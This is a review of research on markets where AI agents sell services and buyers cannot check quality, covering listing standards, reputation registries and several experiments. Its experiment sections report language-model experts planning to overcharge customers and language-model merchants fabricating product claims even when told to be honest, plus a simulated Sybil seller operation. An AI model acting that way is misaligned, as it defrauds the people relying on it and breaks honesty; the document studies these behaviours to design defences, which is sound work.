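Disposable identities weaken both tests and reputations. An unreliable (type L) agent that fails the ten-task test can register under a new name and try again. It needs about ten attempts on average to pass, and has a 65% chance of passing within ten, whereas a type H agent needs 1.04 attempts on average. If each attempt costs t, c_H is about t and c is about 9t, so type L agents stay away only if 10t is greater than g. This condition fails when tests and identities are free.

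Here g has to cover the whole time the credential is valid. If the credential lasts for 100 jobs, passing for type H is worth 37, and the fee for each attempt would have to exceed 3.7. If it expires after ten jobs, a fee of about 0.37 would be enough, but reliable agents would have to take the test ten times as often.

Reputation can make overclaiming less profitable, because an agent loses future income if buyers catch it. Mittal estimates the loss at roughly pgδ/(1 − δ), where p is the chance of detection in each period and δ is how much the agent values income one period later. With δ at 0.9 and p at 20%, the loss is 1.8 times g, which is enough to deter overclaiming, but an agent that can start again under a new name loses almost nothing.

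Some work has no good test. The test data may be private, the output may vary too much between runs, or nobody may be able to say whether an answer is right. Mittal accepts that in such cases the lemons problem may have no solution at the protocol level.

### What agent listings verify today

Mittal compared three common ways of listing an agent's abilities: A2A's Agent Cards, the tool descriptions in the Model Context Protocol (MCP, Anthropic's standard for connecting agents to tools), and function calling. All three describe how to call a tool or agent, but none has a field for how often it succeeds, what evidence supports the claim, or when that evidence expires.

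This remains true of A2A version 1.0. Ghumare (2026) reports in *A2A v1.0* that the specification was frozen on 12 March 2026 and that routing agents read a card's list of skills to decide where to send work. Ghumare describes the examples in that list as "closer to product copy than to documentation". The field list in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* describes skills as things the agent "is likely to succeed at", but it has no field for the probability of success. An operator could add a success rate through the protocol's free-form extensions, but other agents would need to know how to read it.

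Version 1.0 supports signed cards. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) describes the signatures as a way to verify identity. They can show who published a card and that nobody has altered it, but an unreliable agent can sign a false claim as easily as a true one. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a public directory, lists 421 providers and grades their cards on whether they follow the specification. Of these, 258 do, but the grades don't measure how well the agents perform.

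Other systems also focus on identity and security. Google's *Announcing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* presents an open standard for finding tools and agents across organizations, with a "trust manifest" that proves authenticity and compliance with rules such as the US health-privacy law HIPAA. Ethereum's *ERC-8126* proposes a risk score from 0 to 100 based on security checks. An agent could do well on all of these checks and still summarize contracts badly.

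*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) comes closer to verifying ability. It proposed three public registries on a blockchain, for agents' identities, client feedback, and independent checks of agents' work. In the third, the Validation Registry, a validator scores a piece of work from 0 to 100 and can link to supporting evidence. A later text, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, states that the protocol can't guarantee that advertised capabilities work. It also lets the agent's owner choose the validator and request each check, so an owner could submit only the agent's best work. A high average score therefore wouldn't show how often the agent succeeds.

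The identity and feedback registries went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026 and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. Xiong, Li and colleagues studied all three blockchains until 13 May in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026). They found no confirmed deployment of the Validation Registry on any of the main networks. Feedback was available, but much of it came from reviewers whose behaviour suggested coordinated fake accounts.

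| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback once those reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

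The last row gives a rough real-world cost for faking a reputation. It is a few cents at most, so faking is profitable whenever being trusted is worth more than that. *AgentValve* (2026) notes that if a buyer requires an average rating of 90, one top score lifts the median rated agent above that threshold on each of the three networks. These figures show that the feedback is a poor signal of ability, but not that reliable agents have left. So few registered agents offer a live service that such departures would be hard to detect.

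Two further proposals include parts of Mittal's design. *TessIndex* (2026) proposes a registry of tamper-resistant receipts from tests of an agent's claimed capabilities. A draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, combines a signed credential and a public log with a trust score based on an agent's behaviour. Neither is yet part of A2A's standard card. Apparently nobody has published a test of verified capability fields in a live market, so nobody has measured how much proof would cost reliable agents or how much more it would cost others to fake it.

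## Three experiments on markets where buyers cannot see quality

Mittal's model uses assumptions about how agents behave to predict that reliability falls when buyers can't check claims. In three experiments published in 2026, language models or people made the choices instead. In one, trade stopped completely under some rules. In the other two, trade continued, but buyers lost money on bad purchases or passed up good ones. None of the three let sellers join the market, leave it or invest in quality, so none could produce full unravelling.

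### Services the customer can't judge

A driver whose garage replaces a gearbox often can't tell, even afterwards, whether a cheaper repair would have been enough. Economists call such services credence goods. Because the seller both diagnoses and treats the problem, the seller can do too little, do too much, or charge for work that wasn't done.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated this kind of market with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025. Each market had four experts and four customers. A customer was equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and gained 10 if an expert solved it. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and solved only small problems, while an expensive treatment cost 6 and solved both kinds. Each expert posted a price for each treatment. Customers saw the prices and either chose an expert or stayed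 out and received 1.6. The expert always learned whether the problem was big or small.

Erlei and Meub compared three market conditions. With no rules, an expert could give the cheap treatment for a big problem and charge for the expensive treatment. Under verifiability, it had to charge the price of the treatment it gave. Under liability, it had to solve the problem, but it could still charge the higher price for solving a small problem.

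Standard theory predicts that everyone will trade in the market without rules, but that no big problem will be solved. A selfish expert always gives the cheap treatment and charges the higher of its two prices, p. The customer has a 50% chance of gaining 10, so expects to earn 5 − p and enters if this is at least 1.6. Prices are whole numbers, so competition should bring p down to 3, which leaves the customer with 2 and the expert with 1. The eight participants then earn 12 in total, compared with 24 if every problem gets the right treatment and 6.4 if nobody trades.

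### Why the one-shot markets closed

Erlei and Meub first ran 50 single-round markets for each combination of rules and instructions. The prompt either gave the experts no goal or told them to maximize their own payoff, to care only about fairness, or to maximize the total payoff. The table shows the average prices for the cheap and expensive treatments, followed by the share of customers who entered.

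| Experts' goal | No rules | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 5 and 8, 0% | 4 and 7, 100% | 8 and 8, 100% |
| Own payoff | 5 and 7, 0% | 5 and 9, 0% | 8 and 8, 100% |
| Fairness | 4 and 8, 0% | 6 and 8, 0% | 6 and 8, 100% |
| Total payoff | 2 and 6, nearly 100% | 2 and 3, 100% | 2 and 6, 100% |

Without rules, most experts priced the expensive treatment far above 3. At a price of 8, a customer who expected fraud would lose 3 on average by entering. Experts with no goal or a selfish one did plan to defraud customers, by giving the cheap treatment and charging the higher price every time. Experts told to be fair mostly planned to be honest, which would have left customers with 10 − (4 + 8)/2 = 4 on average. Customers couldn't tell these experts from the others, so they stayed out and missed that gain.

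The customers seem to have responded more to the level of prices than to the experts' incentives. Under verifiability, all of them entered at prices of 4 and 7, even though the expert then earns 2 on the cheap treatment and 1 on the expensive one. A customer should therefore expect the cheap treatment and an average gain of 5 − 4 = 1.

Every customer entered the market under liability because it guaranteed them a solution. At a price of 8, a customer gained 2, only 0.4 more than by staying out, while the expert made 4 on average if it gave each problem the cheapest treatment that worked. Liability restored trade and quality, but most of the gain went to the experts.

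An earlier paper, *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), found an even sharper split with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. No customer entered the market without liability, whatever the experts' goal, and every customer entered with it. When people played both roles, about 65% of customers entered without liability and about 80% with it. Only about 30% of the human experts planned to cheat any customers.

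That trust lowered people's earnings when they dealt with Claude experts that had a selfish goal. Between 44% and 50% of human customers still entered the market when it had no rules. Against Claude experts that had seen no data from earlier markets, four customers together earned 3.58 on average, compared with the 6.4 they would have earned by staying out. Liability raised entry to about 77%, close to the level with human experts.

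Erlei also let human experts hand their decisions to Claude and choose its goal. When customers could see the goal, experts who had chosen to maximize the total payoff took business from selfish ones, and efficiency rose sharply even without other rules. The gain disappeared when the goal was hidden. Revealing the goal helps customers avoid dishonest sellers, but it would not expose a well-intentioned agent that overrates its ability.

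### Repetition restored trade but not honesty

Erlei and Meub then ran 16-round markets, with 15 markets for each combination. They left out liability because it had already solved the problem in a single round. In half of the markets, customers could recognize experts from earlier rounds and keep a private record of each one. Customers never saw one another's experiences.

Experts that attracted no customers cut their prices, and customers entered the market once prices were low enough. With selfish experts and no rules, almost no customers entered at first. Most did from the fourth round onwards, although the experts kept cheating.

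| Rules | Experts' goal | Customers who entered | Big problems undertreated | Reported efficiency | Efficiency with an equal mix of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None given | 77% | 100% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| None | Own payoff | 67% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Reputation | None given | 88% | 87% | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Reputation | Own payoff | 78% | 100% | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Verifiability | None given | 99% | 100% | 0.09 | 0.31 |
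| Verifiability | Own payoff | 89% | 97% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Both | None given | over 99% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Both | Own payoff | over 99% | 100% | 0.35 | 0.32 |

Efficiency is the share of the possible gain from trade that the market achieves, so it is 0 at an income of 6.4 and 1 at an income of 24. Differences in the customers' problems probably explain much of the reported pattern, in which reputation appears to have greatly helped markets whose experts had no stated goal and badly hurt those with selfish experts.

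A market where half the problems are small, everyone enters and every big problem is undertreated has an income of 12 and an efficiency of 0.32. Selfish experts without rules undertreated every big problem, yet the reported efficiency was 0.50, which is possible only if well over half the problems were small. The published prices and profits imply that, for experts with no stated goal, about 73% of the problems they handled were small in the markets with reputation, but only about 40% in those with verifiability alone. The last column keeps the observed entry and undertreatment but assumes equal numbers of small and big problems. Efficiency then ranges only from 0.21 to 0.36, so neither rule seems to have made a large difference.

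The experts' goal mattered much more. Experts prompted to be fair or to maximize the total payoff undertreated at most 13% of big problems, and reported efficiency was between 0.75 and 0.95. Experts that maximized the total payoff lost money on average unless verifiability applied, so their operators would have had little reason to keep them in the market.

Human sellers responded more to the rules. In a 2011 laboratory experiment by Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter, undertreatment fell from 73% with no rules to 36% with both reputation and verifiability. Efficiency rose from 0.13 to 0.46. These efficiency figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-5.1's, because human sellers received an outside payment when they had no customers.

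Reputation may have done little for GPT-5.1 because all four experts in a market ran on the same model with the same goal. A customer who recognized a cheat had no honest expert to switch to. Agents that bid for tasks differ more in ability, so a record of their results could be more useful.

Customers also crowded towards the cheapest expert. In the markets in the table, experts who had at least one customer served an average of 2.5 to 3.4 of the four customers, compared with about 1.6 in the human experiment. If buyers in a task market crowded towards the best bid like this, one overconfident agent could win most of the work at once.

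### Liability for a sincere mistake

The experts in these markets knew what the customer needed and chose to cheat. Liability worked because the rules prevented them from giving the cheap treatment for a big problem. No rule can make an agent complete a task beyond its ability, so liability in a task auction can only penalize the agent for failing.

Suppose success is worth 100 to the buyer and an attempt costs the agent 30. An agent that fails receives no fee and pays the buyer 100 in damages. If it believes its chance of success is p, it breaks even at a price of

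(30 + 100(1 − p)) / p.

Agents A and B from the first section would then bid as follows.

| Agent | Believed chance | True chance | Price asked | Agent's average profit | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 80% | 73 | 9 | 41 |
| B | 90% | 60% | 44 | −43 | 73 |

B asks a lower price and wins the task. The buyer gains more from B than it would from A, because B's operator pays for the failures. But the combined gain of buyer and agent is 30 instead of 50, so the task still went to the wrong agent.

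Liability therefore protects the buyer without correcting the award, much like the payment rule in Chen and colleagues' auction. It protects the buyer only if someone notices the failure and the operator can pay.

### One seller with many names

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) studies sellers that deceive on purpose. In its "Lemon Market", 12 language-model sellers offer used cars to 12 language-model buyers over 50 rounds. A car's quality ranges from 0.1 (poor) to 1.0 (mint), and its value to a buyer is its quality times $50,000. The seller knows the quality and writes a description. In each round, a buyer sees up to five listings with their prices and the sellers' reputations, and buys at most one car.

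After a purchase, the buyer learns the car's real quality and can vote the seller up or down. A seller's reputation is the share of positive votes among its last ten. The buyer also sees its own last ten purchases, but the sellers' names are hidden.

One deceptive operator controls several of the 12 seller identities, an arrangement known as a Sybil attack. All of its identities sell poor cars as better ones, and they write in different styles so that the listings don't look alike. When an identity's reputation falls below 0.3, the operator drops it and opens a new one with a reputation of 0.8. Even if all votes are honest, they may not stop the operator from replacing identities this way.

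Karten and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 as buyers. When the deceptive operator used three false identities, it received less than 5% of sales revenue, whichever model was buying. With nine, it received between 10% and 17%, and the Claude and GPT buyers let more false sales through than the Gemini buyers. Three-quarters of the sellers were false in the second case, so the buyers were clearly not choosing at random. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect reputations while the false identities' reputations fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but buyers didn't use this gap consistently.

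Even a few false sales can wipe out buyers' gains. A buyer who pays $46,250 for a mint car, the middle of its normal price range, gains $3,750. A buyer who pays the same price for a poor car sold as mint loses $41,250, which cancels the gains from 11 honest sales.

The number of bids fell from about ten per round when there were three false identities to about six when there were nine. Buyers declined more listings, but they also had fewer good cars to buy, because the false identities replaced honest sellers, whose number dropped from nine to three. The fall in bids therefore may not reflect lost trust alone. Trade continued at the lower level, and the honest sellers could not leave.

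Karten and colleagues tested a defence, a "Skeptical Guardian" prompt that told buyers to compare each price with the usual range for the claimed quality and to weigh the description against the seller's reputation and their own past purchases. When the deceptive operator used six false identities and the buyers were Gemini models, the prompt cut the operator's share of revenue by about 30% without reducing trade much. Buyers went from large losses to nearly breaking even.

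Karten and colleagues also trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, to act as a guardian. During training, its detection rate for false sellers rose from 88% to 92%, while the number of false identities grew from three to about seven. It accepted only 17% to 33% of honest offers, so it was safe partly because it bought little.

To compare models, Karten and colleagues combined several measures of market health into an Economic Alignment Score:

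¼ × [(1 − bankruptcy rate)(1 − price volatility) + detection rate × (1 − deceptive purchase rate) + market survival rate + profit].

The trained model scored 0.79, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60 and GPT 5.4 scored 0.38. Only the second of the four terms measures resistance to deception. The other three mainly reflect a separate simulation in which shops undercut one another until they go bankrupt, so a high score doesn't show that a model can judge hidden quality. The frontier models' results come from only three runs per setting.

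The attack is very different from sincere overconfidence because the operator knows that its cars are poor. An unlikely combination of price, description and reputation can reveal a false listing, but an overconfident agent's bid may be internally consistent even though its estimate is wrong. In both cases, though, taking a new name removes the record that buyers would need.

### Accuracy labels for human buyers

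*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether information about quality helps buyers choose better. In the experiment, 330 people recruited online each made 30 decisions. The tasks were to identify skin cancer in images, approve or reject loan applications, and spot fake hotel reviews. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned 30 coins, worth about $0.10, for each correct answer, and found out after every decision whether the answer was right.

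Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor, depending on the group, and participants weren't told how many. With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they also saw each system's score on an accuracy test. All good systems had high scores, but so did a third of the poor ones, whose flaws lay in their training data. Full disclosure added a rating of data quality, which exposed the remaining poor systems. Erlei and colleagues tested full disclosure only with nine poor systems, in a group of 30 people. The other six groups had 50 people each.

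Based on earlier studies, they assumed that people would get about 55% of answers right on their own and so earn 16.5 coins per decision. The table compares that amount with what people should earn by delegating, and shows how much the accuracy scores changed actual earnings.

| Poor systems out of ten | Random choice: coins per decision | Random choice among high scorers: coins per decision | Change in actual earnings with scores, per ten decisions |
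|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.3 | 24.2 | +36 |
| 6 | 13.5 | 19.5 | +24 |
| 9 | 6.8 | 10.1 | +8 |

The gains were equivalent to about 1.2 more correct answers in ten with three poor systems and about 0.8 with six. With nine, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance, and even someone who used the scores perfectly would have done better without AI, because three of the four high-scoring systems were poor.

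The scores helped people choose better systems but didn't change how often they delegated. Without scores, people picked poor systems about as often as they would have by choosing at random. With scores, their choices were close to the best possible when there were three poor systems, but when there were six, they picked a poor one about 15 percentage points more often than they needed to.

In Erlei and colleagues' regression, the scores made up for about two-thirds of the earnings lost when the number of poor systems doubled from three to six. Without scores, the doubling cut earnings by 39 coins per ten decisions. People who had scores and faced six poor systems earned 14 coins less than people without scores who faced three. Erlei and colleagues suggest that the scores offset the doubling, which is a stronger claim than their regression supports.

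Participants learned little about the market from experience. They overestimated the number of poor systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Groups with no or partial disclosure delegated 60% of decisions with three poor systems, 48% with six and 33% with nine. They were right to delegate less when there were more poor systems, but people with nine still delegated far too often.

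Full disclosure raised earnings by 91 coins per ten decisions compared with no disclosure, equivalent to about three more correct answers. People almost always avoided the poor systems, but they delegated only 57.7% of decisions even though they could identify a system that was right 90% of the time. This cost them an average of 147 coins over the 30 decisions, or about 18% of what full delegation would have earned. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident in their own judgement, wanted control or distrusted AI, but didn't test these explanations. If overconfidence is the reason, buyers passed over a better agent because they overestimated themselves, much as a market passes over a better agent when a worse one bids overconfidently.

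Trade continued in this experiment, but poor choices and missed delegation reduced what buyers earned. Prices and the mix of systems were fixed, so the results don't show whether good sellers would have left.

The AI systems submitted no bids, and the experimenters supplied accurate scores at no cost. The experiment therefore supports using checked results to counter sincere overconfidence, provided that someone can produce them for real agents. Because the good systems were equally good at all three tasks, participants only had to avoid bad systems, whereas a task auction also has to match each task to the agent that is best at it.

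## Reputation in repeated job markets: two simulations

Agent B (90% stated, 60% completed) at first wins work from the better agent A (75% stated, 80% completed), but each job B does adds to a record that the buyer can use to correct its later bids. Suppose the buyer gives an agent's own statement, m, the same weight as ten past results. After n jobs with s successes, the buyer estimates the agent's chance of success as

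(10m + s) / (10 + n).

B starts at 0.90. After ten jobs, with six successes on average, it has fallen to 15/20 = 0.75, level with A, and from then on A tends to win. The overconfident bids have left the buyer with about two fewer completed tasks, because A would have completed eight of the ten. But if B registers under a new name after every ten jobs, it starts again at 0.90 each time and A gets hardly any work.

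In two simulations, language-model agents competed for business while a platform kept public records of this kind. Agents couldn't leave either market, so neither simulation could produce full unravelling. However, one did let agents choose whether to invest in quality.

### How AI-Work awards jobs

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar first presented AI-Work, a simulated freelance platform, in December 2025 and describe it in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2026). In the main comparison, ten agents compete for 100 rounds. Each round offers up to 16 jobs of four types, with budgets of about $4 to $10. An agent either bids for up to five jobs, naming a price for each, or spends the round training for one type of job. It can take on at most three jobs per round.

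Each agent has a hidden skill between 0 and 1 for every type of job, starting at 0.4. A round of training closes a tenth of the gap between the agent's skill and 1, so one round raises it to 0.46 and ten rounds to 0.79. The quality of a finished job is the agent's skill plus or minus a small random error. In the main experiments, the language models choose the bids and the training but don't do the jobs, so their real ability to do the jobs doesn't affect the quality.

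Apart from some random variation, clients rank bidders by

score = reputation^0.6 × (budget / price)^0.4.

To beat a rival with a reputation of 0.8, an agent with a reputation of 0.6 must therefore ask for less than 0.75^1.5 = 65% of the rival's price. The winner receives its full price no matter how well it does the job.

Reputation is public and separate for each type of job. The platform calculates it as

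reputation = (r + a) / (r + s + 1),

where r adds up the quality of the agent's past results and s adds up how far each fell short of 1. Both totals halve before a new result goes in. The market average, a, covers the last five results on that type of job and counts as one extra result. An agent without a record starts at this average.

Old results fade quickly under this rule. If an agent always delivers a quality of 0.8 and the market average is 0.6, its reputation settles at 0.73. One complete failure lowers it to 0.47, but it rises to 0.60 after one normal job and 0.70 after three.

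Training also changes an agent's reputation, because the platform then publishes a benchmark score equal to the agent's new skill. An agent that bids and wins nothing gets the same training and benchmark for free. An agent that wants to train can therefore do at least as well by bidding a very high price, since it will either lose and get the training or win and earn a lot. So the share of rounds in which agents choose to train understates how much they improve.

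### Self-assessment without ability claims

The agents in AI-Work bid only prices and never state a chance of success, and Chiu and colleagues didn't vary how much agents inflate their claims of ability. An agent that overrates its skill can still ask too high a price or train too little, but either mistake tends to lose it work. With A and B, overrating skill wins work instead, because the buyer believes the inflated number.

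Chiu and colleagues compared eight models from 2025 with two fixed strategies. "Specialist" always prefers the same jobs, and "Greedy" bids for the jobs with the biggest budgets.

| Agent | Share of all earnings | Winning price as share of budget | Bids won | Rounds spent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0% | 55% | 93% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 74% | 59% | 2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 13.0% | 78% | 56% | 6% |
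| Qwen3-235B | 12.7% | 87% | 47% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 73% | 53% | 13% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 9.9% | 79% | 45% | 6% |
| Kimi K2 | 9.6% | 76% | 50% | 12% |
| Specialist | 7.1% | 91% | 34% | 21% |
| Greedy | 5.2% | 80% | 22% | 11% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.7% | 86% | 19% | 0% |

GPT-OSS-120B earned the most by bidding the lowest prices. An agent that asks for 55% of the budget can beat one that asks for 80%, even with a reputation a fifth lower. The order of the leading models is uncertain because the 95% intervals on their shares extend about 4 to 6 percentage points either way.

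In a separate test, all the language-model agents ran on GPT-5 and differed only in their prompts. Agents prompted to assess their own skills, study their competitors and plan ahead each took 14.3% of earnings, compared with 9.7% for agents prompted simply to reason step by step. Chiu and colleagues then tried every combination of the three instructions. Adding the self-assessment instruction raised an agent's average share from 10.2% to 14.8%, while each of the other two added about 3 percentage points.

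This is good evidence that prompting an agent to think about its own ability helps it compete, but it doesn't show that the agent's assessment became more accurate. The instruction also told the agent to consider whether it needed more training, which could have helped by itself. Clients may not have benefited, since an agent can only increase its share by taking it from other agents.

In a second analysis, Claude Sonnet 4 read 1,600 ten-round stretches of the agents' reasoning and scored the self-assessment in each from 0 to 6. The scores correlated with earnings at 0.74 after allowing for differences between models. However, Sonnet gave high scores for sensible inferences from past results, and didn't compare the agents' conclusions with their hidden skill. Success may also have given agents more to reason about. The simulator knew every agent's skill, so comparing it with the agents' own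 estimates would have measured accuracy directly.

### Prices, investment and concentration

When the platform revealed the previous round's winning prices, agents undercut one another. Chiu and colleagues tested this under ten versions of the market's rules, and late in the run winning prices were lower in every version. On average, they fell from 71% of the budget to 61%.

Lower prices could make training less worthwhile, which would be a step towards unravelling. In Chiu and colleagues' main experiment, agents trained less when they could see prices. But training late in the run fell in only five of the ten versions. With the standard settings, it rose from 14.4% of rounds to 21.4%.

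Paying agents in proportion to the quality of their work raised the share of rounds spent training from 19.3% to 23.7% on average and more than doubled a measure of clients' benefit, from 0.31 to 0.66. The small increase in training seems unlikely to explain all of that gain. If the measure deducts what clients pay, some of the gain comes from paying less for poor work.

Agents in AI-Work kept investing under flat fees, whereas investment stops in Mittal's model of unverified claims. The agents had a reason to improve because the platform observed the quality of every job and included it in their reputation.

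The results on concentration come from 100 agents that acted at random, not from language models. Chiu and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents earn the same and close to 1 when one agent earns everything. The coefficient was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64, because agents had a separate reputation for each type and different agents could lead in different types. With few types of job, inequality also rose sharply when each agent could take on more jobs at once. Software agents can run many copies of themselves, so in a real market there might be no limit on how many jobs an agent can take on at once.

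### Newcomers and incumbents

No agent joined AI-Work partway through a run, so the simulation didn't test how newcomers fare, but its formulas suggest what would happen. Suppose an incumbent and a newcomer both deliver work of quality 0.9 and the market average is 0.6. The incumbent has a reputation of 0.80 and asks $8 for a job. The newcomer starts with a reputation of 0.60 and has to ask for less than $5.20 to win. After one job, its reputation rises to 0.75 and it can ask for up to $7.26.

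If the job costs $6 to do, the newcomer loses about 80 cents on its first job and can profit on the next. Entry is this cheap because the platform measures quality almost exactly. If the platform recorded only whether a job succeeded, and newcomers succeeded 90% of the time, one in ten would fail its first job. Its reputation would drop to 0.30, and it would have to bid less than $1.84 to win the next job. It might give up even though it is as good as the incumbent.

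AI-Work came closest to testing entrenchment in an experiment with four agents and two types of job. In round 30, Chiu and colleagues swapped the budgets, so the low-paid type became the high-paid one. Agents with the three-part prompt moved into the work that now paid more, but went back to their old speciality when established agents outbid them.

Chiu and colleagues suggest that platforms give agents with lower reputations a better chance of being matched. If a platform reserves a tenth of its jobs for newcomers that complete 60% of them instead of 80%, its overall success rate falls by 2 percentage points, but it learns which newcomers are good. Learning this takes more than a few jobs per newcomer, since an agent that completes 80% of tasks succeeds in six or fewer of its first ten about 12% of the time.

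### When the platform sees only complaints

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a market without accurate ratings from clients. Language-model merchants write their own product listings, using catalogues from real brands. Each merchant sees some of its product's true attributes and its rivals' listings, and may add claims such as "fully waterproof." A claim counts as fabricated if the product's full record doesn't support it.

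Under competitive pressure, the four models tested fabricated 63% to 80% of the attributes they added, even when told to be honest. When language-model shoppers compared an honest listing with a copy that had one made-up feature, every model chose the false listing at least 80% of the time.

The platform can't check attributes and sees only each merchant's complaint rate,

D = p_det × H + p_false × (1 − H) + noise.

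H is the harm from false claims, which grows with the amount of fabrication and with the merchant's reputation, because trusted merchants reach more buyers. Misled buyers complain with probability p_det, and satisfied buyers complain by mistake with probability p_false. Each round, the merchant's reputation R, also between 0 and 1, recovers a little and then falls by

c × (1 + λR) × max(0, D − τ).

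The threshold τ protects honest merchants from mistaken complaints. The platform sets it slightly above the lowest complaint rates among its merchants, which gives 0.075 in the simulation. The factor with λ makes the penalty harsher for trusted merchants, assuming that buyers check their claims less closely and complain less. With λ at 3.6, a merchant rated 0.9 loses about two and a half times as much reputation as one rated 0.2 for the same complaint rate. The platform also chooses c, the overall strength of the penalty.

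These settings don't require the platform to check any product, but they depend on assumptions about the market. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the platform can't tell from complaints how quickly scrutiny fades as reputation grows, so it has to assume a value for λ. The usual way of estimating τ also works only while nearly honest merchants are the largest group. A new platform full of merchants that fabricate most of their additions might mistake the resulting complaints for background noise.

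Honesty pays for a merchant if the extra sales from a false claim are worth less than the future sales it loses through a lower reputation. Yang and colleagues don't calculate where this point lies. Small lies cost nothing, because no penalty applies below τ, so the most profitable policy is to lie a little. A merchant escapes the penalty as long as

H ≤ (τ − p_false) / (p_det − p_false).

With p_false at 0.05 and p_det at 0.90, the limit is about 3%. But a λ of 3.6 implies that misled buyers are 4.6 times as likely to complain about the least trusted merchants as about the most trusted. If p_det falls from 0.90 to 0.20, the limit rises to 17%. The models were poor at exploiting this gap. When told to stay just below the threshold, they fabricated 47% to 77% of their additions and lost their reputations.

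### Did the penalty make merchants honest?

The penalty alone barely changed what the merchants claimed. Fabrication fell only when Yang and colleagues also added a note to the merchant's prompt after its reputation dropped. The note told the merchant that "whatever you CHANGED in your last listing is hurting you" and to reverse the change. When the note stayed in the prompt for the rest of the run, it and the penalty together cut fabrication by 57 percentage points in Gemma-3-27B and 62 in Llama-3.3-70B, both open models, and by 17 points in GPT-4.1-mini and 34 in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

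Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, because the note never mentions honesty and merchants that faced no penalty kept fabricating. As a control, they gave other merchants a neutral note of the same length at the same times, and it had almost no effect. But the neutral note didn't tell merchants to undo anything. The merchants may have been following the original note's instruction to reverse their last change, and in a market like this that change is often a false claim. Sending the same instruction to merchants that face no penalty would help settle the question. A real platform would also need each merchant's operator to accept the note, since the operator controls the prompt.

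Explaining the incentive in advance had much less effect. When the prompt stated every round that false claims lead to complaints, a lower reputation and fewer sales, fabrication stayed near 50%, compared with 6% to 31% with the note.

Yang and colleagues measured welfare by adding the share of buyers misled into a purchase to the share of sales that honest merchants lost through mistaken complaints. Their rule had the best result of the seven policies for all four models. Honest merchants kept all their sales under it, compared with 91% under a flat penalty and 96% under three standard reputation rules. Part of the benefit to buyers doesn't depend on merchants changing their behavior, because a merchant with a poor reputation sells less. However, every merchant in this comparison also received the note, so the welfare results don't show what the penalty would achieve without it.

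### When an inflated claim pays

Payments for truthful reports can remove the gain from exaggerating within a single round, whereas reputation works only through later income. Suppose an inflated claim earns an agent 0.10 now, and the platform detects it with probability 0.3. If detection costs the agent L in future income, honesty pays when

0.3 × L > 0.10, which means L > 0.33.

If an agent caught inflating earns 0.05 less on each of its next ten jobs, then L is 0.50, the expected loss is 0.15, and honesty is more profitable. This changes if the agent can escape part of the loss.

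| Situation | Income at stake | Expected loss | Does inflating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten or more jobs ahead under the same name | 0.50 | 0.15 | No |
| Agent can start again under a new name at a cost of 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Seven jobs left | 0.35 | 0.105 | No |
| Six jobs left | 0.30 | 0.09 | Yes |
| Model update erases the record after four jobs | 0.20 | 0.06 | Yes |

A new identity must cost more than 0.33 to deter inflation, counting any income the agent loses while it rebuilds its reputation. Every honest newcomer would have to pay that cost too. Chiu and colleagues note that the job sites for AI agents that appeared in early 2026 are cheap to join and verify little, so an agent caught inflating could probably return at almost no cost.

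Ordinary failures weaken deterrence too. Suppose the platform can't tell an inflated claim from bad luck, and penalizes an honest agent with probability 0.1. Inflating then adds only 0.2 to the chance of a penalty, so L has to exceed 0.50. An honest agent would also lose an average of 0.05 per job for failures that weren't its fault. A forgiveness threshold like τ reduces these undeserved penalties but lets small exaggerations through.

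The threat of lost income, like stakes and truthful payments, doesn't deter sincere overconfidence. But a buyer who reads an overconfident agent's record properly can still use it to correct the agent's bids.

### Hard tasks and changed models

A raw success rate can rank agents in the wrong order if they do different work. Suppose agent P completes 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, while agent Q completes 80% and 40%. P is better at both, but if four-fifths of P's tasks are hard and four-fifths of Q's are easy, P's overall success rate is 58% and Q's is 72%. A buyer that relies on the overall rates will hire Q, and P will learn to avoid hard tasks.

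AI-Work avoids part of this problem by keeping a separate reputation for each type of job, but all jobs within a type are equally difficult. Real platforms would have to judge difficulty themselves, and dividing records more finely leaves fewer results in each group. Having agents state their probability of success could help. If P states 50% on hard tasks and 90% on easy ones, its results match its statements whatever mix of work it gets. A buyer could penalize agents for the gap between their stated probabilities and their results instead of for failure.

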